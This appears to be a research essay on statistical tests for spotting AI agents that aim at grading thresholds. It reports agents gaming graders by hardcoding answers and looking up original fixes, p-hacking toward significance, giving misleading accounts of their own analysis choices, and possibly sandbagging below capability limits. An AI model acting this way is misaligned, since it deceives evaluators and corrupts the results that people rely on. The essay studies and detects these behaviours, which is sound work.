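When an agent makes only one attempt, scores just below the pass mark are more common than scores just above it. When it retries until it passes, scores just above the mark become 15 times as common as scores just below. In 1,000 such runs, Burgstahler and Dichev's test would give standardized differences of −23.4 just below the mark and +20.1 just above it, even though every reported score is real.

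A short formula gives the size of the jump. If each attempt fails with probability *F* and the agent makes up to *n* attempts, the distribution jumps at the pass mark by a factor of

(1 − *F*ⁿ) ÷ [(1 − *F*) × *F*ⁿ⁻¹]

Here *F* is 0.84, so ten attempts produce a factor of about 25. A single retry produces a factor of 2.2, about as large as the jump that de la Rosa and Niebuhr measured in American companies' quarterly earnings.

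The jump occurs because the agent stops once it reaches the pass mark. An agent that keeps the best of ten attempts also passes about 82% of the time, but its scores form a smooth curve that peaks a little above 80. The neighbour test would still give +5.9 for the interval just above the pass mark because of that peak.

An agent that stops when it passes is, by the definition above, aiming at the threshold, but that may be what its user wanted. People often tell coding agents to keep working until the tests pass, and no one can tell from the resulting pile-up whether the programs work.

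### Moving or hiding the pass mark

A researcher can test whether the threshold matters by randomly assigning runs to different pass marks. The next table gives results for the same agent, which again stops at its first pass or after ten tries. In the last column, the agent has no pass mark and submits its first attempt.

| Score | Pass mark 80 | Pass mark 85 | No pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 to 80 | 3.2% | 8.0% | 15.0% |
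| 80 to 85 | 47.6% | 4.9% | 9.2% |
| 85 to 90 | 22.8% | 32.9% | 4.4% |

When the pass mark moves, the pile-up of scores just above it moves too. A pile-up with a fixed cause, such as a scoring sheet that gives 80 points to any complete answer, would stay where it was. Accounting researchers can't run this test at zero earnings, because the reward, the tax rules and the histogram all share that fixed threshold.

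Moving the pass mark does not show whether the agent made honest retries or exploited a weakness in the grader, because scores would follow the new mark either way. If scores still pile up at 80 when the agent has no information about the pass mark, the cause could be the scoring scale or a habit from earlier training. A developer would have to retrain the model with a different threshold to tell which.

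Detecting small effects also requires many runs. If aiming at the threshold raised the share of scores between 80 and 85 only from 9% to 12%, a researcher would need about 1,600 runs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

Vaughan describes an experiment that varied whether AI agents had access to the grader's tests. Without access, Claude Opus 4.7 passed an average of 177 of the 222 tests and GPT-5.5 passed 162. With access, and with a note that passing the tests was not the goal, they passed 222 and 215. The improvement didn't necessarily come from cheating, since a programmer can also learn from tests which features the customer expects. Vaughan is more critical and describes the perfect scores as hiding dead libraries, meaning code that a program contains but doesn't use. The experiment had only 18 runs across two agents and three conditions, so the averages are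 based on very few attempts.

Hiding a grader's tests can also fail in practice. Luo and colleagues examined a task in which the maintainers had blocked an agent's route to protected material. When they repeated that agent's steps, they could not get to the material, but one of seven new attempts found another copy. They removed that copy and ran the task again. A researcher who relies on a hidden grader therefore has to use new attempts to check that it is hidden.

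Agents may also notice that something is odd about a rerun. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave agents smaller samples of a data set. In early trials, the agents noticed mismatches between the samples and the data set's written description, and spent part of their analysis trying to reconcile the two. The researchers then changed the description to match each sample, so that the rerun would look like an ordinary task.

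### The missing near misses

A reader can use a complete log to check whether repeated attempts explain a pile-up. In 1,000 runs with a pass mark of 80, the agent in the example makes an average of 5,183 attempts in total. The log would contain about 777 attempts scoring between 75 and 80 and 476 scoring between 80 and 85. Only 32 of the 777 became final scores, because the agent tried again after the rest.

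If the attempts are independent, the pooled scores have the same distribution as scores from single attempts, with no jump at the pass mark of 80, under any stopping rule that depends only on past scores. Retries alone could not explain a jump there, so a researcher who found one would have reason to look at how the agent produced the passing outputs.

The log has to cover every attempt, including any that the agent scored privately before submitting its work. It should come from the software that runs the agent, not from the agent's own account. Even automatic logs have gaps. For example, OpenAI's models return only a summary of their internal reasoning, so Gunsilius and colleagues treated their count of the times an agent compared results as a minimum.

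In *AGENTLENS*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) used logs to examine how coding agents had passed tasks. They compared each of 1,136 successful runs with other successful runs on the same task, looking for wasted or badly ordered steps. They classed 20.2% of the runs as ideal, 69.1% as solid and 10.7% as lucky. The lucky runs included blind retries, repeated breaking and fixing of the same code, and changes the agent never checked. The share of lucky runs ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across eight models.

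A lucky pass in this sense is not reward hacking, because the final program satisfied the tests. It may not even be lucky. The label depends on how much a run resembles other successful runs and how well it orders its steps, so an unusual but sound method could score badly. Repeating the task would test more directly whether the agent succeeded by luck.

### Grading the same work twice

For AI outputs, the closest equivalent to unmanaged earnings is the score a stricter grader gives the same work. Donelson and his co-authors had a similar measure in restated accounts, but only for companies already in trouble. A researcher can regrade every output from an AI system, including those nobody suspects.

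Hu and colleagues trained models to write computer programs, using a lenient grader with known weaknesses. A strict grader ran the same programs in isolation and compared their answers with the correct ones. In one version of the experiment, the instructions described the weaknesses. The pass rate under the lenient grader rose during training while the rate under the strict grader stayed near zero. Forbidding the models to exploit the weaknesses delayed and reduced the exploitation but did not prevent it.

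Hu and colleagues counted a case as reward hacking only if the program passed the lenient grader, failed the strict one and contained one of the tricks they were looking for. Disagreement between the graders was not enough, because a strict grader can reject a legitimate program for an unrelated reason. The strict grader also accepted some programs that weren't real solutions. Two of the models passed it mainly by writing the expected answers into their programs.

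Graders can also disagree by chance. Suppose half of the variance in the earlier example comes from the quality of the work and half from random error in the grader. Work that scored 82 would then score only 76 on average from another grader with the same standards. Most of the honest work that just passed would therefore fail the second time.

Agents allowed only one attempt provide a fair comparison for agents that can retry. If an agent makes independent attempts and stops at its first pass, its final score of 82 should fall on regrading by as much as an 82 from a single attempt. A larger fall would suggest that the agent had used the grader's feedback more to satisfy the grader than to improve the work. A researcher can also check whether the larger falls are concentrated just past the pass mark, where an agent aiming at the threshold would have had the most reason to seek a few more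 points.

### Significant results from data with no effects

Luo, Sahoo, Hu and their colleagues all studied agents that either passed or failed, so their results cannot show whether scores bunch just past a grader's threshold. Gunsilius and colleagues provide more direct evidence on p-values, where the conventional pass mark is 0.05.

Researchers created 100 data sets from an imaginary trial of an employment programme with 2,000 participants. The programme had no effect on any of nine outcomes, each measured twice. They asked AI agents for one "compelling, defensible finding" and let them choose the outcome, the participants and the details of the analysis. A test chosen in advance would give a significant result about 5% of the time.

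| Model | Significant findings reported |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% |

The agents did not need to falsify anything to get significant results, because they could choose analyses after seeing the data. Each analysis was valid by itself. When the researchers ran Luna's chosen analyses on new data with no effects, only about 4% to 6% of the results were significant. But with 18 independent outcomes, testing each one once would produce at least one significant result in 60% of data sets. Reaching 98% would take 76 independent tests. Sol, Sonnet and Opus typically counted more than 300 tests in their own reports, although many of those would have overlapped.

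A high rate of significant findings does not by itself mean that p-values bunch just below 0.05. For example, an agent could run up to ten independent analyses of data with no effects and stop at the first significant result, reporting the last one if none is significant. Or it could run all ten and report the lowest p-value.

| P-value | One analysis | Stops at first significant result | Lowest of ten |
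|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.01 | 1.0% | 8.0% | 9.6% |
| 0.04 to 0.05 | 1.0% | 8.0% | 6.6% |
| 0.05 to 0.06 | 1.0% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Total below 0.05 | 5.0% | 40.1% | 40.1% |

Both agents report a significant result 40% of the time, but only the one that stops once its p-value falls below 0.05 creates a discontinuity there. The agent that looks for the strongest result produces p-values that pile up near zero, and their distribution is smooth across the threshold.

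Gunsilius and colleagues found clear bunching just below 0.05 when they gave Luna real data from David Card and Alan Krueger's study of 410 fast-food restaurants before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage. They asked the agent for the most statistically compelling finding it could justify, and repeated this on 3,000 random samples of 150 restaurants. Most of the bunching came from changes in the analysis, including how Luna measured employment.

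The agent chose each of the main options at least twice as often when that option gave the most significant result. It also had a default measure of employment, which it used 39% of the time even when another measure would have given a lower p-value. Other AI models judged nearly all of its analyses sound. As with a company's allowance for unpaid bills, each choice could be defensible even though the choices as a whole were not neutral.

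The bunching suggests that the threshold itself influenced the agent, since a search for ever lower p-values would not explain it. But the samples overlapped heavily, because each contained more than a third of the same restaurants, so the 3,000 results are much less informative than 3,000 separate studies would be.

### Correcting a p-value by rerunning the agent

Reruns also allowed the researchers to correct a single result. They first ran the agent's chosen analysis on many smaller samples and divided the samples by whether the p-value was at least as low as the original one. They then gave the agent samples from both groups and counted how often it chose the same analysis again. If *p* is the original p-value, *a* is the share of favourable samples on which the agent repeated its choice, and *b* is the share of other samples on which it did so, then

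corrected p-value = *pa* ÷ [*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*]

If the results do not influence the agent's choice, *a* equals *b* and the p-value stays the same. In the minimum wage data, Luna originally reported that the increase added 2.97 employees per restaurant, with a p-value of 0.025. It repeated that analysis on 12.6% of the favourable samples and 7.2% of the others, and correcting for this difference raised the p-value to 0.043. Because the number of reruns was limited, the true corrected value could be slightly above 0.05.

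In the simulated trials, the correction reduced Luna's rate of false findings from 98% to 5.1%, but the corrected test missed more real effects than a test chosen in advance. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, the corrected test detected the effect in 50% of data sets, compared with 79% for the test chosen in advance. The method relies on the agent to describe its analysis accurately and judge whether two analyses match, though a stronger model checked the matches in the minimum wage study.

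The agents' own explanations were less reliable. In a study of immigration and support for welfare, Luna tested six outcomes and chose the one with the clearest negative estimate. It described the extra tests in its log as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". But it repeated its original choice on 79 of 500 favourable samples and only 32 of 500 others.

Agents sometimes adjusted their p-values for the number of tests they had run. In the minimum wage data, Sol counted 26 analyses and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. On smaller samples it counted from 6 to 194, so the adjustment depended on how many analyses each run happened to try. In the simulated trials, none of the four models returned the adjusted p-value as its headline result, and they gave it in the opening of only 7% to 25% of their reports on significant findings.

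Individual models also behaved differently from task to task. Sonnet 5.5 showed almost no sign of selecting favourable results in the minimum wage data, and explained that choosing the smallest of about 30 p-values would overstate the evidence. It often recognized the famous study, but behaved much the same when the researchers disguised the data. But it reported significant findings in 74% of the simulated trials, where no effect existed.

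Other researchers have checked for p-hacking, which means searching for an analysis that gives a significant result. Gunsilius and colleagues cite *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*, a 2026 working paper by Asher and co-authors, among studies of how prompts affect agents' analyses. Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35* (2026) describes a check of 651 papers that AI agents wrote without human guidance. Such a collection resembles the accounting data more closely than reruns do. The papers examine different questions, so nobody knows how their p-values would be distributed without p-hacking.

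### A new verdict on the same estimates

An agent can also reach a favourable conclusion without changing its estimates. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had two agents test whether more immigration reduces public support for social policy. Each agent ran the study 20 times, from planning the analysis to writing the conclusion, with no memory of earlier runs. The data came from an earlier project in which 73 teams of human researchers tested the same hypothesis.

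In 2 of 20 runs with a neutral prompt, Claude Code concluded that the data supported the hypothesis. When the prompt told it to select supporting results, it reached that conclusion in 18 runs, although the distribution of its estimates hardly changed.

With the neutral prompt, an average run produced 53 estimates. Roughly a fifth were significant in the direction of the hypothesis, so a typical run already contained about ten that an agent could present as support. A careful analyst would set a rule in advance, for example that four of six main estimates must be negative and significant. Alizadeh and colleagues found that the new prompt worked mainly by making Claude Code leave out such a rule, and that the agent did not adopt an easier one instead.

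A histogram of the estimates would miss this change, because the agent dropped the threshold instead of moving results past it. To detect this kind of aiming, a researcher has to compare the verdict with the rule the agent wrote before it saw the results.

The user explicitly asked for supporting results, so the experiment is weak evidence of what agents do without such a request. In another version, Alizadeh and colleagues gave the agents a researcher's anti-immigration views without asking for a particular result. The agents changed their methods, but their estimates and verdicts did not shift overall.

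Gunsilius and colleagues repeated another experiment on the same question, in which agents took on political personas. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 13 of 18 agents with an anti-immigration persona found significant results that matched the persona. With Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, none did. A finding about one model may therefore be out of date within a few releases, so researchers need to repeat these tests more often than accounting researchers repeat theirs.

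### Passes that agents did not earn

Audits of benchmark runs look for reward hacking directly, without relying on bunching at a threshold. Luo and colleagues examined 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks. A program first searched each run's log for suspicious steps, and AI models then judged whether the agent had done the task. The researchers called a pass unearned if the agent had not done the task. They called it a violation only if the log also showed how the agent had bypassed the task or misrepresented its work, that it had done so knowingly, and that this affected the grade or was meant to.

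Two examples show why Luo and colleagues needed the distinction. One agent wrote seven working tests for a program but put them in a new file, although the task required an existing one. The grader passed the work by mistake, and there was no evidence that the agent had tried to exploit the grader. Another agent knew the beginning of the correct answer and invented a value that happened to produce a match. The researchers counted this as a violation because the agent had made its answer fit the clue instead of solving the problem.

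The share of tasks with a confirmed violation varied widely between models on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs.

| Model | Tasks it passed in the comparison | Tasks with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

In many of the violations, agents looked up the original repair, which they could sometimes find in the project's stored history. The researchers did not give every model the same access, so the recent falls may partly reflect changes in what the agents could reach. For that reason, the researchers did not attribute the falls to better behaviour.

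Selection also affects the comparison. When a model stops exploiting a task, it may fail that task, and a study of passing runs then excludes the failed run. Luo and colleagues checked this by comparing the Claude models Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on only the 36 tasks that both had passed. Fable 5 still had violations on 67% of them, compared with 11% for Fable 5.1, so the missing tasks explain only a small part of the fall in violations.

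Judging intent from a log remains difficult. Two of the researchers independently classified 39 runs and agreed on 31. In all eight disagreements, the same researcher judged more harshly. The automatic method matched them on all 31 runs they agreed on, but those were probably the easier cases.

An agent can also copy an exploit it didn't invent. Hu and colleagues gave other models passing programs written by the models they had trained, and told them to use the programs as references. With three such programs from one trained model, Claude Opus 4.7 produced confirmed hacks in 51.5% of its attempts, and with ten it did so in 84.9%. GPT-5.5 did so in less than 1%. Evidence that a program exploits the grader therefore doesn't show where the exploit came from, or whether a model that copied it recognized it as an exploit.

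### Scores held just below a limit

In some tests, the party being judged benefits from a low score. If a developer has to restrict any model that scores above 80 on a test of dangerous abilities, a pile-up of scores just below 80 and a gap just above it would be suspicious. This pattern could mean that the model was sandbagging, or performing worse than it can.

The developer's choices could produce the same histogram even if no version of the model deliberately underperformed. Suppose that versions score 85 on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and the developer tests up to five of them, stopping at the first that scores below 80. About 41% of final scores would fall between 75 and 80, and 4% between 80 and 85. If the developer tested only one version, the shares would be 15% and 19%.

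Moving the limit would again show whether it mattered, and a log of every version tested would reveal the developer's selection. A stricter grader can find flaws in the work of an agent that exploited a weak one, but it is less useful here because even a perfect grader will give a deliberately poor answer a low score. The researcher has to obtain new answers under conditions where a high score carries no penalty and compare them with the originals.
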